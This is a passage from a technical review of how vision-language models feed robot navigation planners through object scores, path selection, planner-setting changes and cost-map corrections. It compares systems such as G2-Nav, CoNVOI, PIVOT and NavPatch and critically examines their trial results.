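- −1 means the object is a person worth following.

A newly detected object gets a score of 3 until the VLM has assessed it. If object $j$ has score $s_j$, position $x_j$ and velocity $v_j$, the cost of the objects is a sum of elliptical hills:

$$C_{\text{obj}} = \sum_j s_j\, \mathcal{N}\big(x_j, \Sigma(v_j)\big)$$

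Here $\Sigma(v_j)$ sets the hill's shape according to the object's velocity. The planner adds this sum to the costs for the goal, solid obstacles and ground outside the chosen region.

With Mundane's dimensions for the hill, a point one metre to the side of a walker has a cost of 0.25 for a score of 1, 0.75 for a score of 3 and 1.25 for a score of 5. Because the hills are added together, five harmless people standing close together cost about as much as one dangerous object. That may be reasonable, since a robot should probably give a crowd more room, but the higher cost comes from the addition, not from any judgment by the VLM.

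The score of −1 turns the hill into a dip, which draws the robot towards somebody who is going its way. By following that person, the robot can keep to the same side of the path as other people and avoid the areas they avoid, even if no sign marks them. The published prompt contains no rule about passing on the left or right, so the robot could pick up the local custom this way. But the dip is deepest where the person is standing, so without the separate lidar-based cost for solid obstacles, the planner would direct the robot to that spot.

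The cost assigned to a person is useless if it is in the wrong place. To find a person's distance, the software looks at the lidar points inside the box around that person in the image, but sometimes it measures the distance to the wall behind them instead. The VLM therefore also checks whether each listed distance and motion fits the images. If the distance looks wrong, the software discards the points it used and searches the box again. If the direction of motion looks wrong, it raises the object's score because the object's true direction is unknown.

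Another safeguard works without the VLM, which took about 4 seconds on average to answer in the live trials. The software marks out a reflex zone 0.8 metres wide along the robot's predicted path. The zone extends as far as the robot will travel in 1.5 seconds, which is 1.5 metres at top speed. Any lidar point in the zone that doesn't belong to a known object triggers a high cost, and the robot reacts at once. The software ignores points on known objects so that the robot can drive beside a fence. As described, the zone therefore wouldn't respond if a person whom the VLM had scored 0 stepped into the robot's path, and only the ordinary obstacle cost would apply.

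*Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (2026) raises a broader objection to scores of this kind. It argues that existing methods, including VLM-Social-Nav, judge each place on its own, so a place has the same cost whatever the situation. It instead has a model rank regions against one another during the route search. The objection applies only partly to G2-Nav, because its VLM receives all the objects in one prompt. However, the VLM scores them without receiving the routes, so a group posing for a photograph might get a 4 whether the way round them is an empty pavement or a busy road.

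Another way to put a large VLM's social judgments on a map is to train a small model to reproduce them. *ViLAM* (2025) does this with attention maps, which mark the parts of the scene that matter for the robot's conduct. The robot does not have to wait for the large model, but the small one relies on judgments it learned in advance. *ViLAM* warns that the planner may need more tuning in dense crowds or unfamiliar places.

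### Eighty-three recorded drives

Liao and colleagues first tested G2-Nav on SCAND, a collection of recordings of people steering robots by remote control through public places. They used 83 recordings, totaling 5.6 hours, and measured how far G2-Nav's planned path was from the human driver's. They then removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Distance from the driver's path (m) | Orientation error (degrees) |
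|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.55 | 15.6 |
| Without choosing the ground | 0.84 | 18.1 |
| Without scoring | 1.12 | 21.1 |
| Without the check on tracking | 0.57 | 16.4 |
| Without the reflex zone | 0.48 | 15.9 |

Removing the scores did the most damage, doubling the distance. But in that version every object had a score of 3, including those the VLM would normally have marked as ones to ignore. Liao and colleagues had tuned the cost map's weights on the longest recording, and they mention no new tuning for the reduced versions. If most objects normally score 0 or 1, giving everything a 3 makes the robot steer away from rubbish bins and distant pedestrians alike, and a lower weight might recover some of the loss. The result is good evidence that treating all objects alike works badly with these weights, but weaker evidence about whether the VLM can distinguish a 2 from a 4. Testing a version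 that only sorted objects into "avoid" and "ignore" would help to settle that.

Without the reflex zone, the robot's path matched the human driver's more closely. Liao and colleagues explain that the drivers were fully aware of their surroundings and didn't need to brake suddenly. When a person ran past the robot at close range, for example, G2-Nav planned an emergency stop, while the driver carried on. That stop counts as an error, although a robot that can't anticipate the runner may be right to brake. A recording also can't show how people would have reacted to G2-Nav, because the people in it were reacting to the driver's choices. The check on tracking made almost no difference to the average, perhaps because it is rarely needed.

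### Six trips down a corridor

The live trials took place in a crowded, 150-metre campus corridor next to a car park. A wheeled-legged Unitree robot made six trips with each method. A supervisor paused the robot if it came within about 0.1 metres of a collision (a safety pause) or tried to enter the car park (a boundary pause). The comparison methods were the dynamic window approach, a social force model, a version of that model that follows human leaders, CityWalker (which learned from videos of people walking), and Fang and colleagues' path selection system. The table gives averages per trip, except for the pauses, which are totals over all six trips.

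| Method | Seconds within 0.3 m of an obstacle | Travel time (s) | Safety pauses | Boundary pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G2-Nav | 6.9 | 278 | 0 | 0 |
| Dynamic window approach | 11.9 | 392 | 2 | 0 |
| Social forces | 4.4 | 352 | 3 | 13 |
| Following leaders | 8.1 | 322 | 6 | 7 |
| CityWalker | 16.6 | 403 | 15 | 9 |
| Path selection | 10.2 | 518 | 10 | 11 |

G2-Nav was the fastest method and the only one that needed no pauses. The social force model spent less time close to obstacles, but it did so by staying in the middle of the path or heading for the car park. The recorded times exclude pauses, so the methods that needed many look slightly better than they were.

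G2-Nav's six trips without a pause are encouraging, but they are too few to show that pauses are rare. If 39 percent of its trips needed a pause, it would still complete six in a row without one about one time in twenty. The six trips total roughly a kilometre, all in the same corridor.

The trials don't establish that G2-Nav is safer than the dynamic window approach, which uses no language model and needed only two pauses, compared with none for G2-Nav. If the two systems were equally safe and the pauses were independent, both pauses would fall to the dynamic window approach one time in four. Path selection needed 21 pauses, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance. But Liao and colleagues ran path selection with the same general-purpose VLM as G2-Nav, whereas Fang and colleagues had trained a model specially for the task, so its poor result may partly reflect the change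 of model.

The corridor trials did not include VLM-Social-Nav. Each team's own system performed best in its trials. VLM-Social-Nav beat its rivals in Song and colleagues' trials, path selection beat VLM-Social-Nav in Fang and colleagues' trials, and G2-Nav beat path selection in the corridor. Nobody has yet compared a cost on movements with a cost on the map using the same robot, VLM and people.

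## Choosing among candidate paths and adjusting planner settings

A vision-language model can choose from a list of safe paths or change the planner's settings, such as the top speed or the weight on keeping to a planned path, without having to assign terrain costs to locations. In both cases, the planner still checks for collisions.

### Numbered points on the ground

*CoNVOI* (Sathyamoorthy, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2024) has the model assemble a path from numbered points. CLIP first picks which of five types of surroundings, such as an indoor corridor or a crosswalk, best matches the camera image. The designers wrote a short rule for each type, such as "move on pavement". The software then takes a grid of positions ahead of the robot, six across and two or three deep, and prints a number on the image at each position the robot could reach in a straight line without hitting anything on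 its lidar map. GPT-4V or Gemini receives the marked image and a request to pick a list of numbers that satisfies the rule.

The software stores the map position of each number, so the model does not have to estimate coordinates. The chosen points become a reference path, and the planner's weighted sum includes an added term that penalises movements ending far to one side of the next point. This term has a weight of 7.5, compared with 10 for heading towards the goal and 7 for obstacles. The model's choice is therefore a soft preference that the other terms can outweigh.

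To find out which parts mattered, the team compared the model's paths with paths people had picked on the same images. They counted a path as unacceptable if, for example, it lay on an obstacle or on a road that could have traffic. The table gives the percentage of unacceptable paths with GPT-4V.

| Surroundings | Numbers on obstacles too | One long prompt for all surroundings | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
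| Indoor corridor | 91 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoors with people | 80 | 22 | 17 |
| Outdoors, several terrains | 37 | 13 | 8 |
| Crosswalk | 19 | 17 | 6 |

Indoors, most of the improvement came from the lidar map, which removed bad answers before the model could choose them. At the crosswalk, the short rule made more difference, but the designers wrote it. Its wording also affected the answers, and a vague phrase like "cross the street like a human" was less reliable than an instruction to stay on the crosswalk.

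On real robots, CoNVOI's routes were closer to a human driver's than any rival's in all four types of surroundings. The measure was the Fréchet distance, roughly the widest gap between two paths when you follow both from start to finish. At crosswalks, the distance was 0.86 for CoNVOI and 2.07 for the best rival, a planner that classifies terrain. In corridors, CoNVOI's lead was small, at 0.52 against 0.58 for Frozone, a method for moving among pedestrians that the team had adapted to keep right.

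Choosing from a list keeps the model from inventing coordinates, but after a series of similar images it sometimes returned numbers in a fixed pattern, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, regardless of the scene. The team added an instruction to treat every query as a new task, but they don't report how often the problem still occurred. Some routes were also wavy because the points are 2 metres apart from side to side. Closer spacing would put more numbers on the image and slow the answers.

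### Complete paths and a smaller model

Fang and colleagues give the model complete paths. An ordinary search returns only the shortest path, so their software scatters anchor points between the robot and the goal and plans a path through each one. It then merges similar paths and keeps three to six. The map it searches contains obstacles detected by lidar and the places where people are likely to be over the next 2.4 seconds.

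The team prompted GPT-4o to choose the path that best follows common social conventions, double-check whether that path would interrupt anyone's activities, and reply with a sentence about each path, a number and a reason. Because GPT-4o was too slow for driving, the team had it label 4,851 images from SCAND and used its answers to train Qwen-2.5 7B, a smaller VLM. The smaller model therefore learned GPT-4o's choices, including any bad ones, rather than those of SCAND's human drivers.

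The team ran three trials in each of four staged scenes: the ladder, the conversation and the queue described earlier, and two people taking photographs. They compared their system with five others. Their robot never entered the area where the person on the ladder might fall, or the space between people who were talking, posing or queuing. GSON, which avoids groups, spent an average of 8.3 seconds in the ladder area because one person on a ladder is not a group. A method trained by reinforcement learning hit the ladder. The results are good, but they cover only 12 trials in scenes where the team had decided in advance what the robot should do.

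Some of the good conduct came from the planner, which produced the list of paths the VLM chose from. In a separate test on ten scenes, 39 percent of the planner's paths crossed a group when it ignored people's future movements, and 9 percent did when it accounted for their movements over the next 2.4 seconds. A random pick from the second set would have avoided the groups about nine times in ten. The robot trials did not include a random pick, so they don't show how much the VLM added. The list does seem necessary, because a VLM asked to draw its own path often drew a straight line to the goal, ignoring obstacles and people.

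Before building the system, the team also asked 54 people to choose among three or four paths drawn on each image. In most scenes, the VLM's two most frequent choices included the path most popular with people. This test is lenient, because two paths picked at random would include the most popular one between half and two-thirds of the time.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that merging and filtering can remove the ideal path from the list of candidates. Their prompt requires the model to choose one of the paths, so the model cannot reject them all. In a test by Liao and colleagues on SCAND, this method strayed 0.97 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.55 metres for G2-Nav's cost map using the same VLM. Liao and colleagues blame poor candidates for the method's result.

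### The best path on the list

Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, measured how much would be gained by always choosing the best candidate path. Their planner, a neural network for robots on pavements, generates 64 paths covering the next 4 seconds and scores each one. The software draws the 18 highest-scoring paths on the camera image, and an off-the-shelf VLM picks one or answers "stop". The researchers prompt the VLM to identify the pavement, grass and people first, then reject every path that goes onto grass or too close to a person, and only then consider progress towards the goal.

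On about 2,000 difficult scenes, such as junctions and encounters with pedestrians, the path the planner ranked highest was on average 1.64 metres from the one a human driver took. Gemini 3 Flash, the best VLM tested, chose paths that averaged 1.16 metres from the driver's, and the closest of the 64 candidates averaged 0.39 metres. The VLM therefore achieved 0.48 of a possible 1.25 metres of improvement, or 38 percent. The full improvement was not always possible, because the closest path may not have been among the 18 the VLM received. The human path is also only one good option, and the measure penalises a robot that passes a pedestrian just as politely on the other side.

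On about 3,000 routine scenes, the VLM chose worse paths than the planner did. The choice of VLM also mattered. On the difficult scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average error was 2.27 metres, so the robot would have done better without it. Offering the VLM 18 paths worked better than offering 6, but more than about 24 brought no further gain. Hiding the planner's scores also helped, because the VLM's choices otherwise tended to match them.

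Neither the planner nor the VLM is always better, so the software blends their results. It converts the planner's scores and each path's similarity to the VLM's choice into two sets of probabilities, then takes a weighted average. The VLM's share starts at 75 percent and shrinks as its answer ages, reaching 44 percent at the median delay of 2.7 seconds. If the planner gives path A 0.5 and path B 0.2, and similarity to the VLM's choice gives them 0.1 and 0.6, the blend at that delay is 0.32 for A and 0.38 for B, so the robot takes B. If the answer were 5 seconds old, the VLM's share would be 28 percent and the robot would take A.

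On five real routes, a human operator had to take over 3.49 times per 100 metres with the planner alone and 0.87 times with the blend. When the robot followed the VLM's latest choice until the next one arrived, the rate was 8.15. Peng and colleagues don't give the number of runs, but the differences are large.

Peng and colleagues describe any path the VLM picks as safe by construction, which is too strong, because their planner is a network trained to avoid obstacles and training doesn't guarantee that every path it offers is clear. CoNVOI's planner does check each movement against a lidar map. Peng and colleagues do recognise that the VLM can't help if the list contains no good path. Their VLM can at least answer "stop", which Fang and colleagues' prompt doesn't allow.

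### Changing the planner's settings

*Hey Robot!* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot et al., 2025) lets a user change how a robot drives by talking to it. The robot uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short stretch of motion with the lowest total cost and carries out the first step. An LLM interprets the user's requests and can rewrite the cost, but it can't remove the rules against hitting people and obstacles, because those are separate hard constraints.

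GPT-4o-mini does the rewriting in up to three steps. It first decides whether the current cost can satisfy the new request. If not, it writes code for a new one, such as a cost for following the nearest person. It then rates the importance of each term from 0 to 10, and the software divides each rating by the average rating to get the weights. When a user asks the robot to adapt to its surroundings, the model describes a camera image and uses the description to set the ratings.

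Because of this division, a rating matters only relative to the others. Suppose the cost has two terms for keeping to the path, one for speed, and two for smooth acceleration and turning, all rated 5, so every weight is 1. A user asks for a smoother ride, and the LLM raises the smoothness ratings to 7 but also the path ratings to 9. The average is now 7.4, so the smoothness weights fall to 0.95 while the path weights rise to 1.22. These numbers are invented, but the LLM made this mistake in 2 of 10 attempts at "Be smoother".

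The LLM made no mistakes in 50 attempts at five other requests for new weights, and it wrote a suitable cost in 58 of 60 attempts. In the more worrying of the two failures, it was asked to maximise the distance to the nearest person but wrote a cost that minimised it. The collision constraint would still have prevented contact, but the robot would have approached the person it was supposed to avoid.

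The team then ran each of six instructions ten times in a simulated corridor with pedestrians. All six told the robot to follow a reference path, and five added something else.

| Added instruction | Average speed (m/s) | Closest approach to a person (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 0.22 |
| Drive quickly | 2.56 | 0.19 |
| Drive carefully | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| Factory without humans | 2.55 | 0.33 |
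| Hospital | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| Keep at least 1.5 m from pedestrians | 1.74 | 1.16 |

None of the 60 runs ended in a collision, and the speeds generally make sense. But the robot came closer to people when told to drive carefully than when given no extra instruction. The path-following cost has no term for distance from people, so the LLM could slow the robot down but had no weight it could raise to give people more space. The "factory" instruction was false, since there were people in the corridor, and the robot drove past them at 2.55 metres per second.

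Even when the request specified 1.5 metres, the robot's closest approach averaged only 1.16 metres. Some shortfall is expected because the distance is a soft cost, but the cost formula may also contribute. In a cost that the LLM wrote for a similar request, the published formula compares the safe distance with the square of the actual distance, so a setting of 1.5 would give a threshold of 1.22 metres. A user who is told only that the robot has understood the request would have no way to notice this.

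In a laboratory, a Turtlebot changed its behaviour on request while driving among four people. A motion-capture system supplied its position, so the demonstration did not test whether the robot could locate itself with its own sensors. Generating new weights took about 3 seconds, and generating a new cost took about 7 seconds.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *APPLV*, have a VLM predict planner settings instead of movements, partly because a planner can keep driving with its old settings while it waits for new ones. Their model adjusts speed limits, cost weights and the margin around obstacles to suit narrow spaces. Its input is a drawing of the laser scan and the planned path, so it can't respond to a lawn or a queue. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a system that uses camera images to adjust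 how strict a safety constraint is. This could make a robot more careful near a school, for instance, but a wrong answer from the VLM could weaken the constraint.

### When settings need a map

*LISN* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of five simulated tasks in a hospital and a warehouse. A run succeeds only if the robot reaches its goal and obeys the rules in the instruction. The paper's system, Social-Nav-Modulator, uses GPT-4o to adjust a social force planner, which weights each force, including the pull of the goal.

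The prompt gives GPT-4o the weights for each type of task. For following a person, for example, the weight for people is 2.0 and the weight for the goal is 0.5. GPT-4o only has to identify the task, which avoids the rating problem in *Hey Robot!*, but the designers have to choose the weights.

The system uses a second channel for information these weights can't encode, such as which person is the doctor or which floor area lies inside yellow lines. GPT-4o names the person or area, a segmentation model finds it, and the software adds a cost around it on the map. The table shows the percentage of successful runs. In VLM-Nav, the VLM picks a point in the image for the robot to drive to.

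| Task | Social-Nav-Modulator | VLM-Social-Nav | VLM-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the doctor | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the reception desk | 100 | 50 | 13 |
| Stay in public areas, away from wards | 90 | 30 | 55 |
| Hurry to the forklift, ignoring signs | 100 | 60 | 33 |
| Go to the forklift, avoiding yellow-lined areas | 67 | 0 | 17 |

Chen and colleagues say the other systems lost the doctor because their VLMs answered too slowly. That can't be the whole explanation, because VLM-Social-Nav took 1.8 seconds per answer and their own system took 7.1. But their system had a marker for the doctor on the map, which it kept up to date with lidar between answers. They didn't test the weights and the map layer separately. The layer probably accounts for much of the system's success, since three of the five tasks depend on a particular person or area. All the trials took place in simulation.

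### One lawn and one doorway

Suppose the park has a private lawn and a public meadow, both covered in grass. A cost map can assign a cost of 7 to each lawn cell and 3 to each meadow cell, if the software finds the boundary between them. Raising the planner's weight on grass raises the cost of crossing both. In Cai and colleagues' general formula, each weight applies to every point of the planned stretch, so no choice of weights can give different costs to two places that have the same values in the map.

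Limits have the same problem. A robot 0.5 metres wide that must stay 0.3 metres from the walls needs 1.1 metres, so it fits down a corridor 1.5 metres wide. If the model detects a door that might open and raises the limit to 0.6 metres, the robot needs 1.7 metres and can't use the corridor. Adding a cost only near the door would have moved the robot to the other side of the corridor. Settings are better suited to driving behaviour the user wants everywhere, such as going slowly throughout a hospital.

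A model choosing among paths can avoid the private lawn without anyone marking its edges or assigning it a cost, as long as one of the paths goes round it. But the model can choose only among the paths in view. With 4-second paths, it chooses the next few metres and never compares the 10-cell route with the 30-cell detour. It also has to recognise the lawn again in the next image, whereas a cost stays on the map after the robot has turned away. Fang and colleagues report this weakness with long queues, which may extend beyond the camera's view.

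Path choice is also hard to correct, because the engineer sees only the model's stated reason, which may not be what determined the choice. It may still be useful as a second opinion, and Peng and colleagues suggest consulting the VLM only when the planner is uncertain. In the park example, that would be when a grass cell has a cost of about 6 and the two routes tie.

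## Keeping the cost map correct when answers are slow or noisy

Liao and colleagues limit G2-Nav's robot to 1.0 metre per second, and their prompt gives an average walking speed of 1.4 metres per second. If a robot and a person move towards each other at these speeds, the gap between them closes by 2.4 metres every second. It closes by 4.3 metres in 1.8 seconds, the median delay in NavPatch, and by 9.6 metres in 4 seconds, the average delay in G2-Nav's live trials. The robot also keeps using each answer until the next one arrives. If the software sends a new image as soon as it has an answer, the image used for a 4-second answer is up to 8 seconds old when the next answer replaces it. In 8 seconds, the gap closes by 19.2 metres.

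A lawn doesn't move in 8 seconds, so its cost can stay on the map as long as the robot tracks its own position. Delay matters most for things that move. Noise is a separate problem, because a wrong answer about a lawn also stays on the map.

### Using an old answer safely

One remedy is to keep the slow model's answer about what an object is and use faster software to update the object's position. In *Language as Cost*, by Oh and colleagues, the segmentation model searches each new image for the hazards on GPT-4o's most recent list. G2-Nav tracks every object's position and speed, so a score of 4 assigned to a person moves with that person. Its reflex zone covers objects that the tracker has missed.

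Liao and colleagues measured the effect of delay by holding back the VLM's answers on recorded drives. With a 4-second delay, G2-Nav kept 82 percent of the benefit from the scores and followed the human driver about 0.1 metres less closely. This average loss is small, but averaging over 5.6 hours of driving can hide the few moments when a late answer matters.

Software can also discard old answers. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* describes AlphaAdj, which uses a VLM's caution score to adjust how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle. The software drops each score 1.8 seconds after it arrives and falls back on a limit calculated from distance and speed alone. That limit also applies while a score is in use, so a wrong score can remove the extra caution but can't loosen the constraint beyond the limit.

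AlphaAdj gets a score in 0.158 seconds on average by reading the probability that the VLM assigns to each digit instead of waiting for a written answer. It averages the digits, weighted by their probabilities, so if 3 and 5 are equally likely, the average is 4 and the score is 0.4. This speed requires a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In a test on five pairs of images, with a person in one image and an object in the same place in the other, the model's scores for the two images differed by only 0.14 on average. The difference was 0.80 for GPT-5.6, which was too slow for the robot.

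*TIC-VLA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained planner network that receives the VLM's last answer, the answer's age, and how far the robot has moved and turned since. It trains the network with answers delayed by random amounts of up to 10 seconds. If the VLM placed a doorway 5 metres ahead and the robot has since driven 3 metres towards it, the planner can learn that the doorway is now 2 metres ahead. This correction doesn't work for a pedestrian, who has also moved, so the planner also needs the current camera image.

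### Asking less often

A robot that crosses the same park every day should need few new answers from a vision-language model. CATNAV, by Potnis and colleagues, uses CLIP to turn each camera image into a list of 768 numbers, then measures the distance between that list and those of stored images on a scale from 0 to 2. If the nearest stored image is within 0.55, CATNAV reuses the risk scores stored with the five nearest images, averaging each item's score over the images that have one for it. Otherwise, it requests new scores from Gemini 3.0 Flash.

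Potnis and colleagues report that this cut queries by 85.7 percent. The figure matches the drop in scene queries from 0.042 to 0.006 per second, compared with a threshold so strict that nearly every image counted as new. Total VLM calls fell by only about 60 percent, from 420 to 166, because CATNAV also has the VLM choose among paths and doesn't store those choices. The average delay fell from 17.4 to 3.7 seconds.

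The navigation trials don't show whether the stored scores made driving worse, because none ran CATNAV without its store. CATNAV reached the goal in 34 of 50 runs, and OmniVLA, a model trained to go straight from images to movements, did so in 29. CLIP compares whole images, so a small wet-floor sign in a familiar corridor may not make the image count as new. The reused list would then have no entry for the sign, and CATNAV gives unmatched pixels zero cost. Averaging can also hide a change. If the floor was dry in four stored images, with a risk of 0.1 each, and wet in the fifth, with a risk of 0.9, its average risk is 0.26.

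*PIVOT* describes a system that queries GPT-5 only when the ordinary planner can't find a path. The robot, a large wheeled Warthog, plans on a cost map made from lidar data. When planning fails, the software sends GPT-5 five lidar images with the blocked region highlighted. If GPT-5 estimates that power use, vibration and wheel slip would be low there, the software lowers the region's cost and plans again. If there is still no path, a person takes over. A slow answer does less harm in this system because the robot has no route to follow while it waits.

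The team drove a 1,277-metre route five times with each system. The table gives averages per run.

| Part of the route | Driven autonomously, geometry only (%) | Driven autonomously, PIVOT (%) | Minutes, geometry only | Minutes, PIVOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside buildings | 85.2 | 96.3 | 10.2 | 13.3 |
| Grass | 12.3 | 100 | 8.2 | 13.8 |
| Woods | 22.7 | 92.6 | 12.9 | 24.4 |
| Car park | 100 | 100 | 13.9 | 13.8 |
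| Whole route | 59.6 | 97.0 | 45.2 | 65.3 |

The gains and the extra 20 minutes both came from places where the lidar had registered vegetation as solid. The paper gives 11 human takeovers with geometry alone and 3 with PIVOT as totals for all five runs, which covered 6.4 kilometres. However, its average distances between takeovers, 69 and 413 metres, are correct only if those counts cover a single run, so the five runs probably needed about five times as many takeovers.

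The three remaining takeovers, for a closed gate, a fallen branch and a human-shaped dummy, were all justified. But PIVOT would never query GPT-5 about wet paint or a flat cable, because neither stops the planner from finding a path. When it does query GPT-5, the answer can open ground that the lidar had marked as blocked. None of the three estimates covers harm to whatever is in the way, and a tent might score low on all of them. The result with the dummy is encouraging, but it covers only one object.

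### A fast planner beside a slow model

*Learning Language-Conditioned Traversability Representations for Adaptive Visual Navigation* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents LaTraNav, which runs a slow VLM and a fast planner side by side. The VLM receives an image and an instruction that describes the robot, the destination and any ground the robot must keep to. It passes the planner the internal numbers from which it computes a mask of the permitted pixels, rather than the mask itself, because the mask no longer lines up with the view once the camera turns. The planner, a trained network, combines these numbers with the current image to draw a path.

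The VLM produced 1.21 answers per second, and the planner produced paths at the same rate when it had to wait for each answer. Reusing the last answer raised the planner's rate to 7.32 paths per second, but with no visible benefit on real robots, where the success rate was 94 percent without waiting and 96 percent with it. This may be because each answer took only about 0.8 seconds, so waiting caused little delay.

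Giving LaTraNav's planner the internal numbers instead of the mask improved its paths. On 11,768 test tasks, it drew an acceptable path in 64 percent with the numbers and 60 percent with the mask. A conventional search that could not leave the mask succeeded in only 52 percent, mainly because it found no path in almost a third of the tasks. But only 12 percent of the paths it found strayed noticeably from the permitted ground, compared with 21 percent for LaTraNav, whose planner treats the edge of that ground as a preference it can override.

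### Three corrections to the map

NavPatch, by Sun and colleagues, keeps an ordinary cost map and corrects it one object at a time. Every 5 seconds, a VLM called Qwen3-VL-Flash receives the camera image and names the kinds of object that the lidar map represents badly. For each kind, it proposes one of three corrections:

- Add an obstacle that the lidar registers poorly, such as a cable on the floor.
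- Remove an obstacle that the robot may pass through, such as a curtain.
- Extend the keep-out zone of an object such as a traffic cone, by 0.3, 0.8 or 1.5 metres.

The VLM's answer contains no positions. About six times a second, Grounding DINO searches the latest image for objects that match a phrase, and the segmentation model SAM 2.1 marks their pixels. The lidar and a depth camera then supply 3D points for those pixels, which give each object's position on the map.

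Each look at an object gets a quality score *q*, the product of three fractions:

$$q = \frac{N_{\text{inner}} + 0.5}{N_{\text{mask}} + 1} \cdot \frac{\min(N_{\text{points}},\, 16) + 0.5}{17} \cdot \frac{N_{\text{cluster}} + 0.5}{N_{\text{points}} + 1}$$

The first is the share of the object's pixels that lie away from the edge of the image, where the camera may have cut the object off. The second is low when there are few 3D points. The third is the share of those points in a single cluster, since scattered points may belong to the background. The software scores the lidar and the depth camera separately and uses the better score.

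The software ignores any look that scores below 0.40. It changes the map once the scores of the remaining looks at the same object, taken at least 0.2 seconds apart within a 1.5-second window, add up to 1.0. A single look is never enough, because its score is a product of fractions that are always below 1. Suppose the object covers 1,000 pixels, 800 of them away from the edge, and has 12 points, 9 of them in the main cluster. The score is 0.80 × 0.74 × 0.73, or 0.43, so three such looks are needed. If half the object's pixels were at the edge, the score would be 0.27 and the look would not count.

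The software removes each confirmed correction, called a patch, after 20 seconds without another good observation. If new observations put the object somewhere clearly different, the old patch stays until there is enough separate evidence for the new position.

### A stable answer can be wrong

Sun and colleagues tested four versions of NavPatch on a wheeled robot in five indoor layouts of curtains, cables, cones and boards. Each version made 10 runs per layout, for 200 runs in total. A patch counted as false unless it matched, to within 0.25 metres, a real object that needed that correction.

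| Version | Successful runs (%) | False patches (%) | Objects missed (%) | Looks that changed the map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every look changes the map | 70 | 68.4 | 22.4 | 95.4 |
| Quality check only | 66 | 64.6 | 24.1 | 88.6 |
| Several looks, no quality check | 54 | 54.1 | 27.6 | 5.9 |
| Full NavPatch | 86 | 40.7 | 24.9 | 6.9 |

The full system succeeded in 43 of 50 runs and the simplest version in 35. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance 5–10% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. The full system succeeded in 16 more runs than the version without the quality check, and that gap is much less likely to be due to chance.

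Waiting for several observations without checking their quality made the map steadier but the robot less successful. A repeated error can stay on the map for up to 20 seconds without further observations to support it, and a good correction may arrive too late. If the software instead updates the map after every observation, the effect of a bad one may disappear within a fraction of a second.

Waiting for repeated looks to agree helps only if their errors are independent. If a detector is wrong in 30 percent of looks, independently each time, three looks in a row will all be wrong 2.7 percent of the time. If it makes the same mistake every time from a given position, all three will be wrong 30 percent of the time, and a fourth look from that position adds no information.

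In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026) found such repeated errors when a legged Spot robot returned to places where it had found an object. Its VLM often repeated a miss from nearby positions. For some objects, the record of misses was identical whether the object was still there or the researchers had taken it away. Their software therefore counts a miss as new evidence only if the robot has moved at least 0.5 metres or turned at least 20 degrees. After the first miss, the robot stops using the remembered place as a destination, but the software keeps the memory and never records the object as gone.

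NavPatch does not require a minimum distance between looks. Its robot can take three looks in 0.4 seconds while moving at most 0.32 metres, so they would usually count as one under the rule of Shrote and colleagues. Adding a minimum distance would be easy to test.

### False patches in successful runs

NavPatch succeeded in 86 percent of runs even though 40.7 percent of its patches were false. Many of the false patches were for distant objects, which cover few pixels and are hard to locate. Many also lay outside the corridor that the robot drove along, and an invented obstacle 4 metres to the side of the route does no harm. All ten runs succeeded in two of the layouts, including the one with the highest share of false patches, 47.3 percent.

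The matching rule is also strict. One layout contained just a curtain, and a run succeeded only if the robot went through it. All ten runs succeeded, but the scoring recorded the curtain as missed in two of them. In those two, the patch was probably more than 0.25 metres out of place but still opened a wide enough gap.

Missed objects seem to have lowered the success rate more. In the two layouts that mixed all three corrections, the system missed about 35 percent of the objects and succeeded in 14 of 20 runs. In the other three layouts, it missed between 3 and 20 percent and succeeded in 29 of 30 runs. The mixed layouts were also harder in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

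Sun and colleagues counted 42 missed objects in the 50 runs of the full system. They write that in many cases the VLM had named the right object and correction, but Grounding DINO failed to locate the object reliably. They don't say how many of the errors this explains. Delay also contributed. When the camera turned before the next answer arrived, Grounding DINO kept searching for the old phrases and sometimes matched them to unrelated parts of the new view. A faster VLM would keep the phrases up to date, but even a better VLM would not help the detector find objects it can't locate, such as a cable.

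### Which layer may overrule which

When two NavPatch corrections cover the same cell, blocking takes precedence over clearing, so an added obstacle or extended zone stays even if another correction would remove it. A removal can clear only obstacles that the sensors have detected during the drive, not walls on the stored map or cells whose contents are unknown.

Other systems are stricter about letting the VLM clear obstacles. Oh and colleagues use the higher of the hazard cost and the obstacle cost in every cell, so the VLM can raise a cell's cost but can never open a blocked cell. NORM-Nav, by Huo and colleagues, uses the lidar map to determine whether a curtain is passable, unless a person's instruction specifies this. These designs suggest that a model should be free to add cost but should need permission or independent evidence to remove an obstacle. If the model's answer is late or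 missing, the robot should use the sensors' map unchanged.

Wrongly removing an obstacle from the map is more dangerous than wrongly adding one, and the evidence needed for removal should depend on what might be there. Suppose removing a curtain saves 20 cells of driving. If the "curtain" might be a board, and hitting it would be as bad as driving 50 extra cells, removal is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is below 40 percent. If it might hide a staircase, with a harm of 10,000 cells, the chance has to be below 0.2 percent. NavPatch requires the same evidence total in both cases, and the same total for adding an obstacle as for removing one.

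More looks of this kind would not make a removal safe either. The quality score measures how well the sensors have located the object, not whether it will give way. That judgment comes from the VLM alone, and a painted board could pass the evidence rule as easily as a curtain. The patch also clears an area of the map rather than a particular object. As the method is described, the patch could also clear a person from the map if they stepped through the curtain while it was active, unless another correction blocked those cells. Sun and colleagues assume that the objects they correct stay still, which is reasonable for the curtain but not for the people behind it. The robot could test the curtain by pushing against it slowly and stopping at any resistance, much as the legged robot rubbed the ice before stepping on it.

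## How closely model judgments match people's

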